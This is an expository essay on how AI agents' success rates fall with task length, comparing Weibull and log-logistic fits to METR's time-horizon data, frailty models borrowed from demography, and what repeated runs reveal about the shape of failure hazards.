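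The models all attempted tasks from the same suite, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. If METR's long tasks happen to be easy for their length, every model's curve becomes flatter and every κ falls. Ududec had already found that groups of agents departed from METR's predictions in the same way. Random errors in the recorded human times also flatten the curves. Averaging over easy and hard tasks does too, so Zhao concludes that a κ below 1 shows only that k, the shape within a task, is at least κ. Zhao obtained a κ of 0.53 from simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard.

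The hazard may also rise instead of fall for other kinds of work. On the Project Euler problems that Holmes and Schmitt studied, T80 was between 0.4 and 0.6 of T50 for most models without extra software. On a Weibull curve, those ratios give a κ between 1.2 and 2.2, which means a rising hazard. Ord's revised view is therefore best supported for METR's mix of tasks.

### Three agents with the same T50

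Writing the Weibull curve in terms of T50 makes the effect of κ easier to see:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^κ)

The table compares three curves with the same T50. One has a constant hazard, one uses the κ that Ord gives for most AI agents, and one uses the κ that Hamilton found for people.

| Task length | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sixteenth of T50 | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| A quarter of T50 | 84% | 74% | 66% |
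| T50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times T50 | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Sixteen times T50 | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

The curves cross at T50. A lower κ gives a higher success rate on tasks longer than T50 and a lower one on shorter tasks, because more of the risk comes early. The first quarter of a task contains 25% of its cumulative hazard if κ is 1 (a constant hazard), 44% if κ is 0.6 and 60% if κ is 0.37. On the survival reading, an agent that has got through T50 minutes of a longer task has a 50% chance of getting through another T50 minutes if κ is 1, a 70% chance if κ is 0.6 and an 82% chance if κ is 0.37.

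For a fixed T50, Ord therefore considers a lower κ neither clearly better nor clearly worse. If half of a user's tasks are a quarter as long as T50 and the other half are four times as long as T50, the three agents have nearly equal overall success rates of 45%, 47% and 49%. A κ of 1 suits a user who wants dependable help with short tasks, while a low κ suits one who needs only an occasional success on very long tasks and can easily check the results.

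The disadvantage of a low κ grows as the required success rate rises. With a T50 of one hour, the 99% horizon is 52 seconds if κ is 1 and about 3 seconds if κ is 0.6. With the human κ of 0.37 it would be 0.04 seconds, which is too short to be a meaningful task length. The formula is unreliable that far from the middle of the curve, and METR's log-logistic curve, which fits the data about as well, gives quite different values there.

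Hamilton thought developers should aim for a hazard that falls more steeply. This is compatible with Ord's point, because Ord holds T50 fixed and a developer doesn't have to. Suppose a developer halves an agent's hazard after the first half hour of a task but doesn't change it before then. The agent then does better on every task longer than half an hour and no worse on shorter ones. Its fitted κ falls, but its T50 also rises if it was already above half an hour. A change in κ therefore shows whether an agent has improved only if we also know how the rest of the curve changed.

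METR's 2025 results suggest how hard it is to tell these curves apart. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, summarises them as nearly 100% success on tasks shorter than about four minutes and under 10% on tasks longer than about four hours. For an agent with a T50 of 59 minutes, like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a constant hazard (κ = 1) predicts 95% success at four minutes and 6% at four hours, while a κ of 0.6 predicts 87% and 20%. The summary looks closer to the constant hazard, but it also covers tasks much shorter than four minutes and much longer than four hours, where both curves come nearer to the reported figures.

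### The human gap and the puzzle of Claude Opus 4.5

The low human κ fits the slow decline in people's success rates, which had looked odd under a constant hazard. With a T50 of an hour and a half, a κ of 0.37 gives a 22% success rate at twelve hours, and the rate in METR's study was above 20%. Hamilton fitted κ to the human results, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

Ord took the difference in κ as a sign of "some important gap" between how people and AI agents cope with longer tasks. But the two curves are not fully comparable, because only the human curve combines individuals of different ability. Human failures for what METR calls "non-relevant reasons" also distort the comparison. If these failures happened mostly on long tasks, the human curve is too steep and the true human κ is lower still. Careless failures on short tasks would have the opposite effect.

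Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to be the first model with a more human-like κ. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's initial figures for the model as a T50 of 4 hours 49 minutes and a T80 of only 27 minutes. The T50 was a record, but the T80 was about the same as for older models. A constant hazard with the same T50 would give a T80 of 93 minutes. On a Weibull curve, the two horizons imply a κ of 0.48. The same calculation gives 0.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons were 59 and 15 minutes.

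Yet when Hamilton added Opus 4.5 to the analysis, its κ was similar to that of other agents, while its scale resembled the human value. Ord was "pretty puzzled by this", because a lower κ would have explained the distance between the two horizons perfectly. He suggested that the data on any single model might be too noisy. This seems plausible, since a κ of 0.6 with the same T50 would have given a T80 of 44 minutes instead of 27, a difference within METR's usual error bars. METR's error bars for the T50 of Opus 4.5 were even wider, at 110 to 1,268 minutes on the old tasks and 170 to 729 minutes on the new ones. Calculating κ from the two horizons also relies on METR's log-logistic curve, whereas Hamilton's fit used the run results directly.

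### Why the hazard might fall

Hamilton suggests that the start of a task tests understanding, and that a person who understands the task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while an AI model has a higher rate of random failure throughout. People may also be better at correcting their errors. Fitting a Weibull curve doesn't test these hypotheses, because METR's data doesn't record when an agent went wrong during a run or whether it recovered.

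Repairing a steady share of mistakes lengthens the half-life but does not make the hazard fall. For κ to be below 1, the agent would have to get better at avoiding or repairing mistakes as the task went on, perhaps because it learned how the code worked or built tests that caught later errors. *Beyond the Leaderboard* gives some reason to doubt that agents do this. It describes a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which most agents have a limited ability to detect and undo an error made deep into a long task, so one mistake affects everything that follows. That would fit a higher κ in agents than in people, but it makes error correction an unlikely reason for the agents' κ to be below 1.

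Early misunderstanding could produce a similar curve without any improvement during the task. For example, an agent might misread one task in ten at the start and face a constant hazard on the rest. If it succeeded at 50% of one-hour tasks, it would succeed at 78% of 15-minute tasks and 9% of four-hour tasks. These rates imply a κ of about 0.7 between 15 minutes and one hour, and about 0.9 between one and four hours. Both are close to Hamilton's values for leading models.

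## The logistic alternative and what the choice of curve does to forecasts

The exponential and Weibull curves describe an agent that can fail at any point during a task, where the task's length is the time it takes a human. METR's log-logistic curve doesn't need that assumption. It can describe an agent whose chance of success depends on how hard the task is, with human time as a measure of difficulty. The Weibull and log-logistic curves fit METR's results about equally well, but they give very different estimates of when agents will be reliable on long tasks.

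### Human time as a difficulty rating

METR describes its time horizon as "a measure of the difficulty of a task". A high jumper's success rate falls as the bar rises, and a statistician could fit a survival curve to the results, but the jumper doesn't face a separate risk at each centimetre. If the time a task takes humans measures difficulty as the height of the bar does, learning or error correction isn't needed to explain a falling hazard.

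The two readings predict different results if someone adds an hour of routine data entry to a task. The agent's success rate should fall noticeably if every minute carries a risk, but barely change if human time matters only as a sign of difficulty. METR's data can't show which is right because its longer tasks also tend to be harder. Hamilton wrote of "task time/difficulty" as one quantity for this reason.

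### A contest between agent and task

In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton proposed that longer tasks are harder because they have more subtasks, and so are more likely to include a very hard one. Hilton approximated a task's difficulty by that of its hardest subtask. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of contests such as chess games, gives each competitor a strength, and the odds of A beating B are the ratio of A's strength to B's.

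In Hilton's version, each subtask has a random difficulty drawn from one fixed distribution, and a task has n_T subtasks. The agent also draws numbers from this distribution, n_M of them, and a stronger agent gets more draws. The agent completes the task if its highest number beats the task's highest number. There are n_M + n_T numbers in total. Each is equally likely to be the highest, and n_M of them belong to the agent, so

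Pr(success) = n_M/(n_M + n_T)

Now suppose that the number of subtasks is proportional to human time. The agent has even odds when n_T equals n_M, which happens at T50, so n_T/n_M is t/T50. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by n_M gives

Pr(success) = 1/(1 + t/T50)

This is the log-logistic curve with β = 1. An agent with a T50 of one hour would succeed at 33% of two-hour tasks and 11% of eight-hour tasks. A constant hazard predicts 25% and 0.4%.

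Hilton took the idea from research on the board game Hex, in which an agent with twice its opponent's computing power wins about two thirds of the time. The formula gives the same result when one side has twice as many draws as the other.

When the agent's highest number is fixed, the contest model gives an exponential curve, as the constant-hazard model does. For example, if that number exceeds 95% of all possible subtask difficulties, the agent beats any one subtask with probability 0.95 and all n of them with probability 0.95^n. The contest model gives a log-logistic curve only because the agent's highest number varies between attempts, so the overall success rate is an average of exponential curves with different half-lives.

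In a comment on Hilton's post, Ord welcomed the random difficulties but thought it odd to compare only the two highest numbers. Ord found it more natural to have the agent face the subtasks one after another, with a random probability of success pᵢ at each, so that its chance of completing the task is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. This is the constant-hazard model if every pᵢ is the same, and it resembles Hilton's model if one very hard subtask dominates the product. Ord wasn't sure what curve would lie between the two.

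Random difficulty alone doesn't change the shape of the curve. If the pᵢ are independent draws from the same distribution, the average success rate on tasks with n subtasks is the average pᵢ raised to the power n, which is still exponential in n. A flatter curve requires the subtasks within a task to be easy or hard together. This happens in Hilton's model because the agent uses the same highest number for every subtask.

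Hilton considered both models incomplete. The constant-hazard model leaves out recovery from small errors, and the contest model leaves out failures on subtasks other than the hardest. A model in which longer tasks have both more subtasks and harder ones would be more realistic, but Hilton thought METR's data was too noisy to estimate the extra parameters.

### The fitted slopes

In the contest model, only T50 differs between agents, and the slope β should be about 1 for all of them. Hilton ran METR's code on 14 AI models and found slopes between 0.71 (GPT-2) and 1.13 (GPT-3.5), averaging 0.86. The slope for people was 0.56. Hilton had expected slopes slightly below 1, because errors in the measured human times flatten the curve.

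These slopes and Hamilton's values of κ measure much the same thing. At the 50% point, a log-logistic curve with slope β is exactly as steep as a Weibull curve with κ = 0.72β. The average slope of 0.86 therefore corresponds to a κ of 0.62, close to the 0.6 that Ord gives for most agents. The human slope corresponds to 0.40, close to Hamilton's 0.37. A constant hazard (κ = 1) corresponds to a β of 1.39, and all 14 slopes are lower, so METR's results count against a constant hazard whichever curve one fits. But the contest model also predicts a κ below 1, so it isn't specific evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

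For mathematics problems, however, the horizons that Holmes and Schmitt estimated for most models without extra software imply a β between 1.5 and 2.7, which is too steep for noisy human times to explain. The contest model could produce such slopes if a task's number of draws grew faster than its human time. For example, β would be 2 if the number of draws grew with the square of human time. But β would then have to be estimated from the data, and the model would lose its main advantage over an ordinary logistic fit, which was predicting the slope in advance.

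### Typical tasks and the average task

METR's curve gives all tasks of the same length the same difficulty. Item response models, the exam-scoring tools on which METR based its method, can drop this assumption. Suppose 200 students sit an exam with 50 questions. A student's raw score depends partly on which questions were in the exam, so the model estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together:

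Pr(success) = σ(aᵢ(Aⱼ − bᵢ))

Here σ is the logistic function, Aⱼ is the ability of student j and bᵢ is the difficulty of question i. The discrimination aᵢ measures how sharply question i separates strong students from weak ones.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted such a model with AI models as the students and METR's tasks as the questions. In this model, a task's difficulty is an average that rises with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, plus a random deviation. The deviations were large enough that a sizeable share of tasks were as hard as an average task 22 times as long.

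When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean two things. Moss's "typical" horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which the agent succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks of that length.

For example, suppose an agent's odds of success are 20 times higher than on a typical task for half of the tasks at each length, and 20 times lower for the other half. At a length where the agent has a 90% chance on a typical task, its chance is 99% on the easy half and 31% on the hard half, for an average of 65%. The average falls because the agent's chance was already near 100%, so the easy tasks can't raise it enough to offset the hard ones. At a length where the typical chance is 50%, the two halves give 95% and 5%, and the average is still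 50%. The two definitions therefore agree at 50% and differ at higher success rates.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss found a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes. Moss originally argued that METR had been reporting something close to the typical horizon. For practical purposes, Moss recommended the marginal horizon, because users can't choose only tasks of average difficulty.

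METR researchers disputed this in the comments. They argued that METR's curve near one hour reflects every run on every task of about that length, so differences in difficulty among those tasks already flatten it, and METR's horizons should be closer to marginal ones. Moss conceded that METR's horizons were not the typical kind, but doubted that they were exactly marginal.

The size of Moss's gap also depends on how one treats METR's estimated task times. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, also using the marginal definition, and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suspected that Moss's model had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty, and Moss agreed that this was plausible. The distinction between the two horizons is sound, but Moss's claim that METR's 80% horizons are about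 ten times too long is doubtful.

### Where difficulty hardly rises with length

Moss assumed that average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that could rise at any rate but never fall. They fitted one curve for all 26 AI models, using METR's results on 228 tasks. They also fitted a second version, an item response model with random differences between tasks and between families of similar tasks.

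Difficulty rose steadily with task length, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This flat stretch is hard to explain if each minute of human time adds to an agent's risk of failure. With a constant hazard, a 30-minute task has 15 times the cumulative failure hazard of a 2-minute task, and with a κ of 0.6 it still has about 5 times as much. The time people spend reading instructions on METR's shorter tasks could explain the flat stretch, because it could make two tasks differ in human time without differing much in what the agent has to do. The flat stretch could also come from the particular tasks METR included at those lengths.

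Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's published horizons with their own estimates of each AI model's ability and horizon. After rescaling, METR's horizons matched the ability estimates almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than they matched the new horizon estimates. METR's horizons may therefore measure general ability on the task suite better than they measure the length of task an agent can do.

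The time a task takes humans is also a poor guide to difficulty in some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to extend its method to video understanding, where human time correlated only weakly with AI success.

### Which curve fits better

Hamilton compared the Weibull and logistic fits using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures how likely a fitted curve makes the observed results and adds a penalty for each parameter. Both curves have two parameters per AI model, so the penalties are equal and the curve that makes the results more likely scores better. The Weibull scored better for seven AI models and the logistic for the other seven. In Hamilton's hierarchical model, the logistic did slightly better.

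Hamilton's rerun on METR's enlarged suite isn't an independent test of the two curves, because METR's two public releases share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, by Zhao's count.

The statistician Alexander Barry compared a wider range of curves in a METR note of March 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and measured how well it predicted the results for the omitted family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best. The Weibull, METR's usual logistic and a flexible local regression were less accurate, and about equal to one another. Estimating a separate slope for each AI model apparently adds more noise than information.

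Nguyen and Fithian used this shared-slope logistic as their baseline. Both of their models predicted results on held-out families of tasks better than the baseline did, on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the flat stretch matters most. The three fits are nearly identical for the strongest AI models, so the result provides little evidence about the shape of the newest models' curves.

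The Weibull and the log-logistic nearly tie, which is unsurprising because the two curves are so similar in the middle. The table compares a Weibull with κ = 0.6 and a log-logistic with β = 0.86.

| Task length | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|
| One sixteenth of T50 | 88% | 92% |
| A quarter of T50 | 74% | 77% |
| T50 | 50% | 50% |
| Four times T50 | 20% | 23% |
| Sixteen times T50 | 3% | 8% |

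The curves stay within about three percentage points of each other from a quarter of T50 to four times T50, the range in which an agent's results are most informative about T50. They diverge more on very short tasks, where each halving of task length cuts the failure rate by about 34% on this Weibull curve and about 45% on this log-logistic one, and the difference compounds.

For an agent with a T50 of one hour, the log-logistic curve gives a 99% success rate on 17-second tasks, while the Weibull gives 97%. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 3% one with reasonable confidence would take several hundred different tasks of about that length.

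The number of tasks needed grows quickly at higher success rates. Hamilton estimated that at failure rates around 0.01%, a test would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally unrelated to one another. Running the same task many times is a poor substitute because the runs tend to have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs with the fitted probabilities.

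Without such data, Ord slightly favours the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance, even though the log-logistic fits slightly better. That preference depends on the survival reading, since someone who treats human time as a difficulty rating has no particular reason to expect a Weibull curve.

### How far the choice moves published horizons

The choice of curve also affects METR's headline numbers, mainly because of failures on very easy tasks. In a logistic fit, a failure at a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure at even odds. A shallower curve reduces this penalty, so these failures flatten the whole fit, which lowers T80. The flattening also raises T50 for the strongest models, because METR has few very long tasks to constrain the other end of the curve.

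Barry's METR note demonstrates this with Claude Opus 4.6, which had a T50 of about 12 hours. Barry changed all its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes and refitted the curve. The altered agent was strictly better than the real one, but its T50 fell to 9 hours, while its T80 almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

Barry then tried curves that are less sensitive to such failures, including the Weibull, a logistic that never exceeds 99.5% and a curve with thicker tails. Reasonable alternatives lowered the T50 of recent models by up to 35% and raised their T80 by up to 100%. METR's fitting code had mistakenly penalised steep slopes, which produced a similar distortion. Correcting it on 3 March 2026 lowered recent T50s by up to 20%.

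Other uncertainties are at least as large. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the T50 of Opus 4.6, so a 35% change stays well inside it. Barry considers task selection the most important source of uncertainty. Using only METR's private tasks lowered the T50 of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Errors in the human times also affect the estimated horizons. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of METR's estimates for tasks without a measured time fall within a factor of four. To measure the effect, Barry added artificial noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons moved and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this gave a T50 of 7 hours 38 minutes with the usual logistic, 7 hours 51 minutes with a shared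 slope and 6 hours 49 minutes with the Weibull. Some of the apparent disagreement between curves may therefore come from noisy task lengths, although Barry warns that the extrapolation is very uncertain.

The growth rate of horizons is more stable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, accounting for uncertainty in the human times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the variation between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

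### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

Suppose agents' T50 has just reached some length, such as a working day. The wait until T99 reaches the same length depends on how many doublings T99 is behind T50 and how long each doubling takes.

The lag follows from each curve's formula. The log-logistic horizon at success rate p is

T_p = T50 × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Under the logistic model, T99 is T50 divided by 99^(1/β). With β = 0.86, the average of Hilton's slopes, T99 is about 1/209 of T50, a lag of 7.7 doublings. With a constant hazard, T99 is 1/69 of T50, a lag of 6.1 doublings. The Weibull lag is the constant-hazard lag divided by κ, so a κ of 0.6 gives a lag of 10.2 doublings.

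Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that T50 on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. The table gives the waits at that pace.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, β = 0.86 | Weibull, κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 doublings, 6 months | 2.3 doublings, 8 months | 2.7 doublings, 10 months |
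| 99% | 6.1 doublings, 22 months | 7.7 doublings, 28 months | 10.2 doublings, 37 months |
| 99.9% | 9.4 doublings, 34 months | 11.6 doublings, 42 months | 15.7 doublings, 57 months |

In November 2026, public models had T50s of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. An agent with a T50 of 27 hours would have a T99 of about 23 minutes under a constant hazard, 8 minutes on the log-logistic curve and 84 seconds on the Weibull. If the trend continued unchanged, T99 would reach 27 hours in September 2028 under a constant hazard, March 2029 on the log-logistic curve and December 2029 on the Weibull.

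Small differences in the shape of the curve have large effects on the 99% horizon. On the curves in the table, the log-logistic T99 is about 5.5 times the Weibull T99. If κ were 0.5 instead of 0.6, the ratio would be about 23. Ord, working from Hamilton's fits, puts the difference at a factor of 20 and considers 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

The waits are also proportional to the doubling time. The three waits for T99 become 26, 33 and 44 months with the 4.3-month doubling time that Moss estimated, and 39, 50 and 66 months with the 196 days that METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025. Uncertainty about the doubling time can therefore affect these forecasts as much as uncertainty about the curve.

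Moss also showed that four trends in ability over time fitted METR's results about equally well but led to different forecasts of T50. With steady exponential growth, T50 would reach one month in September 2028 on average, and with accelerating growth, in November 2027. With a saturating trend, it almost never reached one month.

The waits in the table assume that the curve keeps its shape as agents improve, so that T50 and T99 double at the same rate. METR expects something like this because its 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, but that means extrapolating from 80% to 99%. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found gives some reason to doubt the assumption. If it also holds at high success rates, T99 would rise quickly from 2 minutes to 30 and then more slowly.

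Agents might also have a small failure rate that doesn't depend on task length. One of the alternative curves caps success at 99.5%, a limit Barry chose because some research on human reliability suggests that people fail at between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. With that limit, the wait for T99 under the log-logistic curve rises from 28 to 32 months, and no agent reaches 99.9% success at any task length until the limit rises.

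## The objection that tasks differ: what pooled curves cannot show

Hamilton's Weibull fits gave every agent a κ below 1, and Ord took this as evidence that an agent's failure hazard falls as a task goes on. But κ would also be below 1 if each task had a constant hazard and tasks of the same length differed in difficulty. The pooled completion hazard falls for the same reason when an agent retries a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Success rates at different task lengths can't distinguish the two explanations, however many tasks METR adds. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information, but using it requires assumptions that are hard to check.

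### Frailty in demography

Demographers met the same problem in the study of death rates. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979), in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, gave each person a fixed frailty z, which multiplies a hazard of death that depends only on age:

μ(x, z) = z × μ₀(x)

At any age, a person with a frailty of 2 is twice as likely to die in the next moment as a person with a frailty of 1. Because "the frail tend to die first", as Vaupel later put it, people still alive at 80 are hardier on average than those who were alive at 60. The death rate of the whole cohort therefore rises more slowly with age than each person's own risk. Vaupel and colleagues concluded that standard methods underestimate how fast individuals age.

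The same selection can make a constant risk look like a falling one. For example, released prisoners reoffend at a lower rate the longer they have been out. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, showed that this could happen without anyone's risk changing. In their example, 80% of a group have a constant hazard of 0.06 per unit of time and the other 20% have one of 0.01, so the hazard for the whole group falls from 0.05 towards 0.01.

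Selection can even hide a rising hazard. If a batch of machines includes some defective ones, the batch's failure rate may fall at first, although no machine's own hazard is falling and the sound machines are wearing out.

Vaupel and Yashin warned that patterns like these lead to bad policy when an intervention depends on how individuals respond. The proposal to train agents for a more steeply falling hazard runs the same risk. If κ mainly reflects how varied METR's tasks are, such training would target a pattern that may not exist within any task.

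In a 2025 footnote, Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's tasks, noting that a constant hazard might hold "for every task, even if it isn't visible in the aggregate". Ord did not return to this point when he gave up the constant hazard in 2026.

### Constant hazards that average to METR's curve

Zhao turned the footnote into a set of theorems, using a frailty model in which the individuals are tasks and the event is failure. The probability that an agent succeeds at a task with human time t and frailty Z is

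p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

The shape k is the same for every task, and a high Z means the task is hard for its length. Z can have any distribution, as long as that distribution is the same for short and long tasks. The pooled success rate S(t), which METR's curve describes, is the average of p over all tasks of length t.

Suppose that every task has a constant hazard, so k is 1. Suppose also that the hazard λ varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/60 per minute. The pooled success rate is then

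S(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × 60e^(−60λ) dλ = 60/(60 + t) = 1/(1 + t/60)

This is the log-logistic curve with a β of 1 and a T50 of one hour, which Hilton derived from a contest between agent and task. Half of the tasks have a half-life above one hour, a quarter above two hours and 25 minutes, and a quarter below 30 minutes. The pooled failure hazard falls from 1.7% per minute at the start to 0.8% after an hour and 0.3% after four hours, even though each task's hazard is constant.

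Zhao showed that averaging constant-hazard curves in this way can produce every log-logistic curve with a β of up to 1 and every Weibull curve with a κ of up to 1. The slopes that Hilton fitted to METR's data averaged 0.86, so the objection applies in full to a typical agent. It doesn't apply when β is above 1, because the hazard then rises before it falls, and averaging constant-hazard curves never produces a rising hazard.

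Under either explanation of a falling hazard, a supervisor can have reason to become more confident as an agent keeps working without failing. In the example above, an agent has a 33% chance of completing a randomly chosen two-hour task. If the prefix assumption holds and the agent gets through the first hour, its chance of getting through the second is 67%. The supervisor should be more confident because the agent's survival is evidence that the task is one of the easier ones. But the agent isn't working more safely than before, and a supervisor who already knew how hard the task was would have no reason to become more confident.

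### Why the curve gives only a lower bound

The pooled hazard can also fall when the hazard rises within every task. Zhao proved that, in the frailty model, a pooled log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any within-task shape k ≥ β, but not from a smaller k. For a pooled Weibull curve with shape κ, k can be any value of at least κ.

This limit comes from how failure probability falls on very short tasks. Halving a task's length divides its cumulative hazard by 2^k, which divides its failure probability by at most 2^k. The average failure probability over many tasks can't shrink by a larger factor, however much the tasks differ. On a log-logistic curve, halving the length of a very short task divides the failure probability by almost exactly 2^β, so β can't exceed k, and averaging over unlike tasks can only flatten the curve.

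There is no upper limit on k, because for every k from β upwards, some distribution of frailty produces the curve. If k equals β, frailty has an exponential distribution. If k is larger, the distribution's tail is so long that its mean is infinite, so a few tasks of each length must be enormously harder than the rest. For a Weibull curve, k equals κ only if all tasks of the same length are equally hard, and a larger k again requires frailty to have an infinite mean.

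If κ is 0.6, the hazard within a task might fall (k = 0.6), stay constant (k = 1) or rise in proportion to progress through the task (k = 2). More data on success rates would make the estimate of κ more precise but wouldn't narrow down k.

The bound also weakens the original case for a constant hazard. An exponential pooled curve has a κ of 1, so k would be at least 1, and exactly 1 only if tasks of the same length were equally hard. METR's tasks of the same length clearly differ in difficulty, so under the frailty model even a perfect exponential fit would have implied that the hazard rises within tasks.

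Zhao offers a quick check on β for any agent with a log-logistic curve. T80 is T50 divided by 4^(1/β), so β is at most 1 whenever T80 is at most a quarter of T50. In METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.5, T80 was only 9% of T50, which doesn't settle the direction of the hazard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly on the boundary. On Holmes and Schmitt's Project Euler problems, the ratio was well above a quarter for most models without extra software. In the frailty model, averaging over problems can hide a rising hazard but cannot create one, so only a rising hazard can produce ratios that high.

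### What a second run adds

Economists have a similar difficulty when they study how long people stay unemployed. Each person's chance of finding a job might fall the longer they are out of work, or the most employable people might find jobs first. One solution is to observe several spells of unemployment for the same person. METR's data is similar in that it includes several runs of each agent on the same task.

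Suppose that the runs are independent, so that two runs at a task both succeed with probability p². In the frailty model,

p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

Two runs have twice the cumulative hazard of one, which is the cumulative hazard of a single run at a task 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging both sides over all tasks of length t gives Zhao's main result:

pass^2(t) = S(2^(1/k) t)

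With a constant hazard, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task. If k is 2, the equivalent single task is 1.41 times as long as the repeated one, and if k is 0.8, it is 2.38 times as long.

The table applies the formula to a pooled curve with a β of 0.8. All three shapes give the same single-run success rates, so only the pairs of runs distinguish them.

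| Task length | One run succeeds | Both succeed, k = 0.8 | Both succeed, k = 1 | Both succeed, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of T50 | 75% | 60% | 64% | 70% |
| T50 | 50% | 33% | 36% | 43% |
| Four times T50 | 25% | 14% | 16% | 20% |

In the row for T50, two runs would both succeed 25% of the time if the agent had the same 50% chance at every task of that length, and 50% of the time if it always solved half of the tasks and never solved the others. Results nearer 50% mean that tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty. Those differences flatten the pooled curve, so the curve for a single task must be steeper, with a higher k. The high share of unanimous results that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's repeated runs therefore suggests a high k.

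To estimate k, Zhao first fits a logistic curve to each agent's success rates, much as METR does. Zhao then calculates, for each task, the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded, and slides the fitted curve sideways until it matches those shares. On a logarithmic time axis, the shift is 1/k doublings of task length. A shift of exactly one doubling means a constant hazard, a smaller shift means a rising one, and a larger shift means a falling one.

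Testing for a rising hazard doesn't require the Weibull formula. If the average hazard within a task never increases, the second half of a task adds no more cumulative hazard than the first, so a task of length 2t has at most twice the cumulative hazard of a task of length t. Succeeding once at length 2t is then at least as likely as succeeding twice at length t. If an agent is more likely to succeed twice at length t than once at length 2t, its average hazard must increase somewhere. However, a shift of more than one doubling doesn't prove that the hazard falls throughout a task.

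The same reasoning extends to more runs. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría's *The reliability gap* (2026) compared METR's single-run horizons with the task length at which four runs all succeed half of the time. The four-run horizon was shorter by an average factor of 2.33 in METR's older data and 2.39 in its newer data. If the hazard were constant within every task, the factor would be 4. The observed factors correspond to a k of about 1.6, although Merlet Echavarría treated them as a measure of reliability and did not model what happens within a task.

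### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied the method to METR's two public releases. The older one contains 41,629 runs, and the newer one, which uses the enlarged suite, contains 24,008. The main analysis left out runs flagged with fatal errors and kept every model that had attempted at least 60 tasks two or more times, which left 33 models in the older release and 20 in the newer. Zhao refitted the curves to 1,000 random samples of whole task families to get a 95% interval for each model's 1/k. Five models in the older release and ten in the newer had a T50 of at least 100 minutes, and Zhao classed these as "frontier".

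Zhao repeated the analysis with different tasks, weights and rules for excluding runs. None of the 626 usable intervals supported a declining hazard, because none lay entirely above one doubling. The same was true of the 43 intervals based on pairs of runs from different batches. This is weaker evidence against a declining hazard than it may appear, because the analyses reuse the same runs and many of the intervals are wide enough to include one. Zhao describes the result as "a failure to detect k < 1, not evidence against it".

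The frontier models show some evidence of a rising hazard. The table counts the models whose interval for 1/k lay entirely below one doubling. The totals vary because Zhao couldn't estimate 1/k for every model in every analysis.

| Runs or tasks included | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
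| All pairs, every task weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only tasks of up to four hours | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | – | 0 of 6 |

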